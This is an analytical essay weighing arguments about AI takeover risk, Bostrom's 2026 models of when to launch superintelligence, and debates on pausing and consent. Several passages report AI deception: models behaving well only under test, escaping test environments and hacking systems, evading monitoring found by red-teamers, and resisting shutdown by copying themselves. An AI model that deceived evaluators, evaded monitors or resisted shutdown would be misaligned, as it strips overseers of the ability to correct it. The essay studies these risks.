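Yudkowsky and Soares compare building a superintelligence to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't bring back for repairs. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one piece of software produced numbers in imperial units and another read them as metric. NASA learned from the loss and launched more probes, but if people lost control of a superintelligence, there might be no one left to try again.

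This argument holds even if AI engineers are no more careless than other engineers. If each independent attempt at a hard engineering problem has a 50 percent chance of success, a team that gets ten attempts has a 99.9 percent chance of succeeding at least once, compared with 50 percent for a team that gets one. Bostrom's 2002 claim that trial and error can't work for existential risks was partly true by definition. Yudkowsky and Soares add that AI might actually be such a risk because the tests people can survive may not resemble the situation that matters.

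Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, expect many informative failures before anyone trusts an AI system with important decisions, because the system would first have to work well on less important ones. If a company told a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible, and it broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, the company would shut it down and redesign it. A system that took instructions so literally would therefore never come close to having the power to harm everyone.

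This is more reassuring if AI improves slowly, because the last system too weak to take over will then be very similar to the first one able to, and the weaker system's good behaviour will be decent evidence about the stronger one. But the opportunity to take over would still be new. A cashier who has never had the key to the safe may be honest, but the lack of thefts from the safe doesn't prove it. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that some AI models already show a degree of deception, and regard it as an engineering problem to keep working on. Unless that work succeeds well enough, passing the tests could give people false confidence.

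It is also unclear whether a misaligned AI would want to take over. The usual argument is that power helps with almost any goal, so systems with very different goals would all seek it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that an agent can find something useful without being willing to do anything to get it. More money would help Thorstad, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Anyone who predicts catastrophe because power is useful has to show that many AI systems would seek it even if that meant permanently disempowering humanity.

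An AI system can be misaligned without being dangerous, for example if it cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea. Thorstad says a dangerous system would have to give human disempowerment far too little weight, or value something else so much that nothing could outweigh it. He finds no good argument that developers will build such a system. Some mathematical theorems are meant to show that most goals favour keeping options open, which gives a system a reason to avoid being shut down. In his view, these theorems don't establish that AI would seek power on a catastrophic scale.

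Thorstad disputes an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which people tell a superintelligence to cure cancer as fast as possible and it gives everyone tumours so that it can test more drugs. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, by now an old model, whether it would do this. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. He concludes that language models understand human instructions too well to make the mistake Russell describes, and notes that many known cases of AI learning the wrong goal come from much simpler systems, such as a game-playing agent that learned to collect keys instead of using them to open chests.

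This is a good reply to Russell's example, in which the system misunderstands what people want. It is a weaker reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect a superintelligence to understand what people want but pursue other goals. A chatbot's answer can't settle whether they are right, because a system with bad goals would have a reason to give the same answer. Thorstad's criticism is enough to reject the near-certainty in the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. But it identifies a gap in the argument for takeover rather than evidence against takeover, so it doesn't show that the chance is below the median AI researcher's estimate of 5 percent.

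### Noticing what has gone wrong

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why people might not recognize a dangerous system. New models have shown abilities that their developers did not predict, and the tools for studying a model's inner workings can produce plausible but wrong explanations. Deception would make this worse, because if a system behaves well only when it detects a test, more tests of the same kind will make people more confident without making them safer.

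Narayanan and Kapoor think the defenders have the advantage, because developers can look inside the system they are testing, use other AI systems to check for deception, and put several layers of security between an AI and anything important. They also call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could find out whether it is. Their example is the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements resolved the uncertainty. By contrast, they think more observation is unlikely to settle whether there will be a nuclear war in the next decade.

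AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the idea that a danger in this category can be given low priority. The asteroid supports that objection. Astronomers kept observing it when the chance of impact was 2 percent, and their measurements didn't bring it any closer. AI companies, however, learn about more capable systems largely by building them, so they might not find out for certain that a system could cause a catastrophe until it does.

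In 2026 outside researchers found some failures before they caused wide harm. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, described one case in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026). Two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI used to watch its internal AI agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. They also found that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by getting rewards for success. OpenAI reports in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) that it now monitors every such run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. Trial and error is supposed to work this way, but in this case people were looking for the gaps. It is harder to know whether an uncooperative AI would have exploited them without anyone noticing.

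METR was less reassuring about Anthropic, which had claimed that misalignment in its models posed a low risk of catastrophe as of July 2026. In its October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report, METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

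If METR is right, AI companies are working hard to remove the main thing keeping these models safe. The models' good record would then be weak evidence of how a more capable model would behave, which is the problem Yudkowsky and Soares describe. Testing can also go wrong before release. Reuters reported in December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed cases of AI agents escaping test environments and hacking other systems.

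### Agreeing to stop

Even if people notice a danger, enough of them must agree to act. Steven Pinker's answer to the fear of an all-powerful, malevolent computer was not to build one. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, 2023) develops this idea into what Swoboda and colleagues call the checkpoints argument. Before an AI could kill everyone, people would have to automate the whole economy that supports it or give it control over weapons of mass destruction, and they could reconsider at every major step. Richards and colleagues therefore expect the danger to become visible in advance, and think that making human extinction from AI a global priority now would distract from problems such as surveillance and disinformation.

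Swoboda and colleagues find the argument most promising before anyone has built a superintelligence. But it works only if people can tell that they are about to build something dangerous and then cooperate to prevent it. In March 2023 an open letter asked AI companies to pause training their most powerful systems for six months, and no leading company did. Swoboda and colleagues expect cooperation to be harder when the potential profits are larger.

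Narayanan and Kapoor reply that companies have often competed by neglecting safety, and that regulators have long known how to stop them. Both happened with American steamboats, meatpacking plants and mines. Safety is in a company's financial interest once it has to pay for the harm it causes. Among companies developing self-driving cars, the cautious Waymo overtook the more aggressive Cruise, which lost its licence in California, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit after being notoriously lax about safety.

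These examples are encouraging, but they all involve accidents frequent and clear enough for regulators to know whom to punish. Fines and lawsuits can't deter a company from risking extinction in the same way, because nobody would survive to enforce them. An agreement on AI would also have to include more companies and governments than one on nuclear weapons would have at the start of the nuclear age. FAS's *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers* (2026) points out that nuclear weapons began inside government, while much of AI development is private. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis, although rival armies may have the strongest reasons not to slow down.

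Agreement also takes time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, favours starting with laws that make companies disclose more, so that legislators can later write stricter rules based on evidence. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* objects that this makes little sense if, as Amodei believes, powerful AI is only one or two years away. California's law requiring large developers to publish safety frameworks took effect in January 2026, more than three years after ChatGPT's release.

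In November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that they have adequate safeguards. Altman and Brockman suggested measuring ability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. According to The Next Web (November 2026), they said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

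Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied within days in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but thought perplexity was a poor measure because it misses much of what makes a model capable, companies could easily game it, and it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. That push could be serious, because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at carrying out tasks without making it better at predicting text. A company could therefore stay under the limit while its systems became more dangerous.

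The exchange is better evidence of willingness to cooperate than anything that followed the 2023 letter. However, a limit needs a measure that companies accept and a way to catch companies that exceed the limit, and neither exists yet. Developers in other countries would also have to take part.

### Reversing the mistake

Many people assume they could just turn off a dangerous AI. Richards and colleagues add that it would have little reason to attack people, because it would depend on them for electricity, computer chips and repairs. They argue that a superintelligence would want to preserve humanity for the same reason that people want to preserve plants that produce oxygen.

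Swoboda and colleagues think this underestimates a superintelligence. It could make money on financial markets, persuade people to help it, or copy itself to other computers before anyone tried to shut it down. It might also make itself so important to power grids and banks that turning it off would itself be a disaster. Part of this reply follows from the definition of superintelligence, since anything that beats people at persuasion and planning will be hard to outwit. The reply doesn't prove that a real AI system would have all these abilities at once, or that intelligence alone could overcome a shortage of machines and money.

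Still, the argument from dependence holds only while AI depends on people, and many companies are trying to automate the work it needs people for. Even an AI that needed human workers might not need all eight billion people, or need people to be in charge.

Companies can withdraw today's models. In 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its two most capable models, and the company disabled them for every customer within hours, according to Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*. This shows that a company can reverse a release quickly if it controls the computers running the model and society can manage without it. Withdrawing a model would be much harder if hospitals and power companies had already reorganized their work around it.

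People might also lose the ability to reverse course even if no AI rebels. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on human participation. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI could do most of this work better and more cheaply, these institutions would have less reason to serve people's interests.

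Humanity could lose its influence through a long series of sensible decisions. A company replaces its managers with AI because its competitors have, a government comes to rely on taxes from AI companies instead of taxes on wages, and people get most of their news and conversation from AI. People can normally use one institution to fix another, for example by electing a government that regulates companies. This becomes much harder if the government depends on those companies for income and voters depend on them for information. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of influence could be permanent, and that humanity might eventually lose the resources it needs to survive.

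Oil-rich countries offer a partial precedent. Some governments funded by oil have had little need to please their citizens, but Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one. So institutions can survive even if the state depends less on people's work, although Norway still needs its people as workers, voters and soldiers. Sienicki and Sienicki also point out that delegating decisions to AI doesn't by itself permanently disempower people, because they may keep the right to overrule it and the means to replace it.

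Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep control of AI because it is profitable. They predict that more and more jobs will consist of supervising AI and telling it what to do, and that businesses will avoid poorly controlled AI because it makes too many mistakes. This is a good reason to doubt that companies will hand important decisions to unreliable systems. But Kulveit and colleagues worry about systems that work well. If an AI makes better decisions without a supervisor, the market will reward the company that removes the supervisor.

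### Slow adoption and resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor argue more broadly that there will be plenty of time to adapt. They distinguish between better AI methods, the products people build with them, and the adoption of those products. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganize their workers. The AI AlphaZero learned chess by playing itself for a few hours, but self-driving cars took over two decades because mistakes on a real road can kill. So AI could improve suddenly and still take decades to transform the economy.

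The argument from slow adoption is much stronger for jobs than for extinction, because delays at hospitals and factories wouldn't stop a misaligned system inside an AI company, where the newest models are used first. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan themselves say that an attacker can cause harm without going through slow organizational change. *AI is not normal technology*, an online essay, adds that AI may differ from past technologies in other ways even if its effects arrive gradually.

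Narayanan and Kapoor also describe the median outcome they expect and decline to give probabilities. Someone could agree that AI will most likely spread slowly and remain under human control, and still think there is a 5 percent chance of catastrophe. In assessing extinction risk, that 5 percent chance matters more than the median outcome.

Kapoor and Narayanan rely on resilience against misuse and other fast-moving dangers, as Wildavsky did. Their main example is computer security. When the internet let teenagers bring down major shopping websites, companies paid people to report flaws, improved their software and tested it automatically, and governments didn't restrict access to computers. The tools for finding flaws were freely available to attackers, but defenders benefited more because they had better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan want to protect hospitals and power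 grids in the same way, and to screen orders for synthetic DNA so that an AI's instructions for making a virus are not enough to produce one.

They prefer this to limiting who can have powerful AI. They think AI has no scarce ingredient like enriched uranium, because the techniques for building it are widely known and freely available models are only months behind the best ones. If restrictions delay access by only a few months, people should use that time to prepare. In slides about AI as normal technology, Narayanan was optimistic about how prepared society was for catastrophic risks, writing, "We have work to do but we’re on track." By May 2026, he and Kapoor were calling governments' record on resilience underwhelming.

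Many of these defences would also hinder a misaligned AI, whatever its motives, but others could backfire. Narayanan and Kapoor support competition and the open release of models, so that no company or government has too much power, but they acknowledge that this could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend going ahead cautiously and being ready to change course. Changing course may not be possible, because a company can't take back copies of a model it has published for anyone to download. Narayanan and Kapoor also prefer policies that do little harm if their assumptions are wrong, and open release of the most capable models is hard to defend by that standard.

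Their position has since changed somewhat. In 2025 they thought the speed of progress in AI methods was not directly relevant to AI's effects on society. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and plan to measure how close AI is to automating AI research. They still think the pace of human and organizational change will matter more than capabilities, and they call resilience the most neglected defence.

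They see a growing gap between AI's rapidly improving performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended tasks. They had AI agents write research papers, which expert reviewers clearly rejected. If that gap closed, AI companies could improve their systems much faster, and institutions would have less time to prepare, even if the rest of the economy adopted AI slowly.

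### How fast to adopt a technology that might be dangerous

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman modelled how quickly society should adopt a new technology while still learning about its risks. In their model, the technology makes many parts of the economy more productive but may turn out to cause a disaster. If it does, only some industries can go back to the old technology, so the harm is partly irreversible. Acemoglu and Lensman found that society should adopt the technology gradually, and usually speed up as time passes without a disaster.

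A simplified version shows why. Suppose an industry gains *g* for each year it uses the technology. With probability μ the technology is dangerous, and then the chance of a disaster is λ each year, whether or not this particular industry has adopted it. If a disaster happens while the industry is using the technology, there is a chance η that it can't switch back, which would cost it *D* in total. Adopting this year instead of next is worthwhile if

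$$g > \mu\,\lambda\,\eta\,D.$$

If the industry can always switch back, η is zero and it should adopt at once. But suppose a dangerous technology has a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster each year, and the expected loss from being unable to switch back, η*D*, is 100 times the yearly gain. The industry should then wait until the probability that the technology is dangerous falls below 10 percent. Starting from 20 percent, that takes about eight years without a disaster. If the industry were half as likely to be unable to switch back, the threshold would be 20 percent and it wouldn't need to wait.

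Acemoglu and Lensman also found that faster progress can justify slower adoption if the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity. Adopting a year early adds a year of benefits, but an industry that can't switch back suffers the damage in every later year, when the technology is more powerful. Companies that don't bear all the harm they cause will adopt too quickly, and a rule that treats every industry alike generally won't fully correct this.

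Extinction is the extreme case, because nobody would be left to switch back. Each year without a disaster also lowers the estimated risk in the model, but such years are much less reassuring if AI becomes dangerous only above some level of ability. People would then have to learn about the risk from safety research or smaller failures.

If people make a technology safe by using it, as Wildavsky and Barnett argued, then slower adoption also means slower learning. That is a good argument for widely using systems that are too weak to cause a catastrophe and watching what goes wrong. It doesn't justify building much stronger systems before anyone understands the failures of the weaker ones.

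## 2026: Bostrom's comparison with risky surgery

In 2026 Bostrom published the most detailed attempt yet to weigh extinction from AI against ordinary death. He thinks building superintelligence is more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition than like Russian roulette, the comparison other writers had made. In his simplest model, building it raises life expectancy even if the chance of killing everyone is 97 percent. The answer changes a great deal if waiting makes AI safer or if future generations count.

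### Surgery or Russian roulette

Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery rather than to Russian roulette, whose players are usually healthy and gain little by surviving. His patient has advanced heart disease and will probably survive any given day, but the danger adds up, and without surgery they can expect to live only a few more months. The operation might kill them at once, but if it works, they get many more years in better health. Bostrom puts humanity in the patient's position because about 170,000 people die every day and the rest of us will follow within decades. Yudkowsky and Soares say that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom answers that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies."

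The analogy is right that waiting does harm. But a surgeon can tell a patient how many earlier patients survived the operation, and there is no such record for superintelligence because nobody has ever launched one. A failed launch could also kill people's children, who would survive a parent's failed operation.

Bostrom leaves much of this out on purpose. He counts only the interests of people alive now and leaves the impersonal view for later work, although he had used that view in "Astronomical Waste" to justify delays of millions of years. When critics complained online, he said he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but thought it might be part of a more plausible moral view, so it was worth finding out what it implied.

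### Where the 97 percent comes from

Suppose people must choose between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, the average person has 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old and they live another 1,400 years on average. If it fails, which happens with probability *x*, everyone dies immediately. Launching raises life expectancy when

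$$(1-x)\times 1400 > 40, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad x < 1-\frac{40}{1400} \approx 97\%.$$

If superintelligence added only 20 years, the same calculation would be

$$(1-x)\times 60 > 40, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad x < \frac{1}{3}.$$

So even a modest gain in lifespan could justify a 33 percent risk. If life also became twice as good, the limit would be 67 percent. The 97 percent limit is far above the 25 to 30 percent limit for halving mortality in Jones's models, because Bostrom assumes a much larger gain in lifespan and doesn't discount later years.

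In this calculation, *x* is the chance that everyone dies. Bostrom points out that a misaligned superintelligence might spare some or all of us, so the acceptable chance of misalignment could be higher still. Commenters noted that people might also survive in conditions worse than death, such as permanent servitude, which the model doesn't include. Adding that outcome would lower the limit, perhaps by a lot, since the suffering could last 1,400 years.

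### When to launch

Bostrom asks how long people should wait to launch superintelligence if safety research gradually reduces the risk, because hardly anyone proposes either launching it today or never launching it.

Let *m*₀ be the mortality hazard before superintelligence and *m*₁ the hazard after a successful launch, which makes life expectancy after launch 1/*m*₁. Let *p* be the chance that a launch today would cause catastrophe, and suppose this chance falls at a rate *k* per year. For the average person, waiting slightly longer has three effects, measured here in years of life per year of waiting:

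- They live through that year, which is worth 1.
- They may die before the launch, which costs them *m*₀(1 − *p*)/*m*₁. The factor 1 − *p* is there because they lose a long life only if the launch would have worked.
- The launch becomes safer, which is worth *kp*/*m*₁.

They should launch when the gains no longer exceed the loss. Multiplying everything by *m*₁ gives

$$m_1 + kp = m_0(1-p), \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{m_0-m_1}{m_0+k}.$$

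With 40 years of life left, *m*₀ is 0.025, and with 1,400 years *m*₁ is about 0.0007. Suppose the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent of its value each year. Then *k* is −ln 0.9, or 0.105, and people should launch when the risk reaches

$$p = \frac{0.0243}{0.1304} \approx 18.6\%, \qquad \text{after} \qquad \frac{\ln(0.5/0.186)}{0.105} \approx 9.4\ \text{years}.$$

Waiting that long raises life expectancy from 700 years to about 910. In the model, 21 percent of the people now alive die during the wait, and the survivors then face a 19 percent chance of dying in the launch.

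The next table varies the speed of safety progress and keeps the starting risk at 50 percent. A reader who recoded the model reported a small error in Bostrom's table of waiting times, so these figures are calculated from his formula.

| Yearly fall in risk | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.4% |
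| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.0% |

If progress is very slow, waiting reduces the risk too little to justify the deaths in the meantime, and if it is very fast, a short wait is enough. Waiting for decades makes sense only if the risk starts very high and falls slowly. For example, a 95 percent risk that falls by 1 percent of its value a year justifies waiting 31 years. If the risk stayed at 95 percent forever, launching at once would be best under the model, because a 5 percent chance of living 1,400 years gives an expected 70 years of life, compared with 40 without launching.

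The rule depends only on the risk at the moment of decision, so someone who follows it won't keep putting off the launch. If they repeat the calculation in five years, they will get the same date.

### How many people die while waiting?

The model overstates the risk of dying during a short wait because it assumes a constant death rate. Bostrom's rate of 2.5 percent a year is more than three times the actual rate of about 0.76 percent.

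If *m*₀ is 0.0076 in the main example, people should wait until the risk is 6 percent, which takes 20 years instead of nine. Accounting for aging makes the best wait slightly less than 20 years, because people alive today would have a higher death rate by then.

The difference is also large for people who think the risk is much lower. Suppose it starts at 5 percent, the median answer in the survey of AI researchers. With Bostrom's death rate, waiting is worthwhile only if safety research cuts the risk by more than 37 percent a year. With the actual death rate, a cut of 12 percent a year is enough.

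### Impatience, better lives and aversion to risk

Bostrom then adds several complications to the basic model. The table shows what his formulas give for the main example. Each row includes the changes from the rows above it.

| Assumption added | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 9.4 years | 19% |
| People discount future years at 3% a year | 11.3 years | 15% |
| Life after a successful launch is twice as good | 6.7 years | 25% |
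| People are averse to gambling with their lifespan | 8.4 years | 21% |

Discounting lengthens the wait because it reduces the value of the distant centuries that a successful launch would add. A better life after the launch shortens the wait. But even if that life were infinitely good, people in this example should still wait three and a half years, because the better it would be, the more important it is not to lose it.

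Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them. To model this, Bostrom uses estimates from health economics, in which doubling a lifespan makes it only about 1.67 times as valuable. Someone with those preferences would take the bet only with at least a 60 percent chance of success. Accepting those odds is still quite bold, and a person who would refuse the bet even at 90 percent should wait considerably longer than the table suggests.

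### Pausing at the last moment

Bostrom expects safety research to go much faster once a finished system exists, because researchers could test it and use it to help with their work. He assumes very rapid progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about a year, and then a slowdown as the easy improvements run out.

Suppose the finished system has a 20 percent chance of causing catastrophe. The risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for four months, 25 percent a year for the next year, and 5 percent a year after that. It reaches 13 percent after four months and 10 percent after 16. Under the basic rule, the time to launch is at 16 months, because progress of 5 percent a year justifies waiting only while the risk is above 32 percent.

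Bostrom sums up this strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In some of his scenarios, people should even speed up the early stages to reach the period of fast safety progress sooner.

All of this assumes that people can contain a system capable of killing everyone, study it, and still decide not to release it. If the system could escape or deceive its testers, humanity might lose the ability to correct its mistakes before the release. Pausing earlier would then be safer, even though researchers would learn less from weaker systems.

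Bostrom also warns that a pause could backfire. Development might move to military projects or to less careful countries. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances suddenly when it ends. A temporary ban might become permanent. He is most comfortable with a leading company using its own lead to take extra precautions, since that kind of pause ends when a competitor catches up. But he thinks the current leaders are only a few months ahead, which is too little for the 16-month pause in the example.

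### Letting tests decide

A fixed date is a poor plan if people can learn how dangerous the system is. In Bostrom's model of testing, the risk when the system is ready could be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent, all equally likely. Researchers run a test each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth, and the system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk.

Just before the first test, the average risk is 40 percent. By Bayes' rule, a pass lowers the estimate to 24 percent and a failure raises it to 64 percent. The best policy is to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. In most of Bostrom's scenarios, the expected delay under this policy is short but greater than zero.

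The model assumes that a dangerous system is more likely to fail a test, which might not be true of one that could recognize tests. Bostrom adds that tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

### Giving priority to the worst-off

The best date varies from person to person. In the basic model's main example, someone with ten years left to live should wait only about four months and accept a 48 percent risk. A healthy 20-year-old already has the death rate that Bostrom expects superintelligence to give everyone, so for now they lose almost nothing by waiting.

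Many people think a benefit matters more if it goes to someone who is badly off. Bostrom argues that this favours an earlier launch, because the poor, like the old and the sick, have less to lose. He considers the objection that a person who reaches 70 has already had a full life, so the young, who would want to wait, would have the stronger claim.

Bostrom rejects the view because old age is unappealing mainly when it brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He also cites a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 or over would give up at most one month out of a year of life in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value their lives, but it doesn't show that they would risk their grandchildren's lives to extend them. Bostrom thinks such concerns roughly cancel out, since the young also worry about their parents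 and grandparents.

### Would people agree to the operation?

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström says he found the paper shocking because Bostrom had done so much to make people take existential risk seriously. He doubts that its models describe what people want. He expects that if you asked an average person what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept in order to live to 1,000, they would think you had lost your mind rather than answer 95 percent, 20 percent or even 1 percent.

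One can reply that people often give poor answers to strange questions, and might feel differently if a doctor offered them the treatment. Häggström calls this paternalism. He isn't against all paternalism, but he objects to giving people a 95 percent chance of death for their own good.

Häggström also thinks that restricting the analysis to people alive today leaves out things those people care about. He and many others care about future generations, for example. This objection works even on a person-affecting view, since extinction would defeat the wishes of existing people who want humanity to continue. Bostrom accepted online that many people don't want the world to end, but said this belonged in a separate analysis of how to minimize existential risk, which he hadn't done.

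Häggström's main complaint is that Bostrom never mentions consent. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), Häggström argued that people must give informed consent before anyone exposes them to such a risk. Requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, which even he thinks may be too much. He proposes requiring the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence.

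A majority vote is a much weaker safeguard than the consent a surgeon needs from a patient. If 60 percent of people voted to go ahead, 3.3 billion others would face the risk against their will. A doctor may not operate on a patient because other people voted for it. But requiring unanimity would let one person deny the treatment to billions who wanted it. Häggström's proposal is a reasonable compromise, though he doesn't explain how the world could hold such a vote.

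When a commenter made a similar point about the surgery analogy, Bostrom replied that the patient makes the final decision but still benefits from knowing the odds. He added that the real decision about AI probably won't come from a fully legitimate process, so he was more interested in which way people should try to nudge it. The first point is right, because calculating that something is good for people doesn't give anyone the right to impose it on them. The second is a reason the calculation might be useful, but it doesn't justify launching without consent.

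### Killing 97 percent of people

One commenter noticed a footnote in which Bostrom says that the probability of catastrophe can also stand for the expected fraction of people who die. In his simplest model, a 97 percent chance that everyone dies is therefore equivalent to a plan that certainly kills 97 percent of people so that the other 3 percent can live for 1,400 years. Nearly everyone would find that plan monstrous, but for anyone who cares even slightly about future generations, the 97 percent chance of extinction is worse, because the plan's survivors could have descendants.

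Bostrom replied that the simple model only shows when launching raises life expectancy, and that he never meant to call a 97 percent risk acceptable. He also said the plans differ because actively killing people may be worse than allowing technology to proceed, and because a plan that kills some people and gives others very long lives creates enormous inequality.

The commenter answered that the later models have the same problem with smaller numbers. For example, if the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 5 percent a year, the optimal policy under the basic timing model is to launch when it reaches 32 percent. By the model's standard, that is equivalent to killing about 2.6 billion people for the benefit of the rest. Bostrom's point about inequality explains part of the horror. His distinction between killing and allowing is less convincing, because a company that launches a system it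 believes has a 32 percent chance of killing everyone is actively imposing that risk.

Another commenter asked what would have happened if earlier generations had reasoned this way. Under the simple model, people 1,000 years ago with an average of 30 years left should have accepted a 97 percent chance of extinction for a 3 percent chance of living 1,400 years, because the gamble's expected value is 42 years. Almost certainly, nobody alive today would then have existed. A strict defender of the person-affecting view can say that this would have wronged none of us. Most people will instead conclude that the view leaves out something important, and Bostrom's reluctance to endorse it on its own suggests that he may agree.

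### Longer lives without superintelligence

The surgery analogy also assumes that the patient has no other treatment. Commenters complained that Bostrom modelled safety progress in great detail but never estimated how likely other medical advances were to extend people's lives.

He did consider what would follow if they happened. If people became confident that ageing would slow by 90 percent within five years, waiting 50 years for safer AI would lead to about as many deaths as waiting less than ten years does now. With a smaller advance that doubled remaining life expectancy to 80 years, the basic rule in the main example would recommend waiting 15 years and launching at a risk of 10 percent.

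In reply to the commenters, Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine, or in preserving people's bodies for later revival, would be a good reason to wait longer. But he thought longevity research had been slow and that few people would choose to have their bodies preserved. He gave no probabilities, which is a serious gap in an argument about timing. AI well short of superintelligence might still speed up medical research.

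### Adding future generations

A simple extension shows how much the 97 percent depends on counting only existing people. Let *N* be the number of people alive, and let *F* be the value of all future generations, measured in years of life. Suppose *F* is the same with or without AI, provided that humanity survives. Never launching is then worth 40*N* + *F*, and launching is worth 1400*N* + *F* with probability 1 − *x*. Launching is better when

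$$x < 1-\frac{40N+F}{1400N+F} = \frac{1360N}{1400N+F}.$$

| Value of future generations, *F* | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| 0 | 97% |
| 1,400*N* (as much as the long lives of everyone now alive) | 49% |
| 10 times 1,400*N* | 9% |
| 100 times 1,400*N* | 1% |

These values of *F* are fairly modest. With Bostrom's 2013 figure of 10¹⁶ future people who each live for a century, the limit would be about one in 90,000. But these limits assume that AI leaves the value of the future unchanged. If AI made the future 35 times as valuable, just as it makes existing lives 35 times as long, the limit would again be 97 percent.

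Even modest concern for future generations can change the answer on timing. One commenter supposed that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations. In the main example, they could then wait about 20 years instead of nine and launch at a risk of 6 percent instead of 19 percent.

### Other dangers while waiting

Counting future generations doesn't always favour delay. Without superintelligence, nuclear war or an engineered disease might destroy humanity first, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence could help prevent such disasters. Suppose *F* in the table above is 10 times 1,400*N* if AI succeeds, but only half that if nobody ever builds it, because something else may end humanity early. The highest acceptable risk then rises from 9 percent to 54 percent.

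It rises so much because the choice is still between now and never. If people can launch later, they need to consider only the extinction risk during the wait. Consider someone who cares about nothing except humanity's survival, and suppose that a successful launch would end all other extinction risk. With a background extinction hazard of *M* per year, waiting costs *M*(1 − *p*) and gains *kp*, so they should launch when

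$$p = \frac{M}{M+k}.$$

If *M* is 0.1 percent, they should wait 38 years in the main example and launch at a risk of 0.9 percent. If *M* is 1 percent, they should wait 17 years and launch at 9 percent. Background risk is therefore a good reason not to wait forever. But unless it is well above 1 percent a year, someone who puts humanity's survival first should wait longer than the nine years Bostrom's basic model recommends for people who want to live as long as possible.

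### What if nobody knows how much waiting helps?

These dates all depend on *k*, the speed at which safety research reduces the risk. In November 2026 the economist Li Gan studied what a government could promise without knowing how productive that research is.

Gan's model covers the period between AI that can fully automate software engineering and AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually everything. The numbers follow a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, meaning an irreversible loss of human control. The government wants to keep two promises:

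1. The hazard of catastrophe never exceeds about 5 percent a month.
2. No stage of development arrives more than 12 months late, because a rival country would need about a year to catch up.

Without any safety research, the final system would be 57 times as dangerous as the first promise allows, so researchers would have to halve its hazard nearly six times. On Gan's central assumption, that would take 17 months even if the company used all its computing power for safety. The second promise allows 30 months in total. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, the company cannot keep both promises under any plan.

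One plan works if research is at least 69 percent as productive. The company first spends a year only on safety research. Its computing power quadruples during that year, so it can then repeat its original development schedule with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for more safety research. At 69 percent productivity, this plan cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to 8 percent. Customers would get no AI services for 30 months and would lose 13 percent of the value expected over five years.

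Even a selfish person should accept that delay. If losing control means death, the average person's life expectancy under Bostrom's assumptions is 350 years at full speed and about 1,260 years with Gan's plan.

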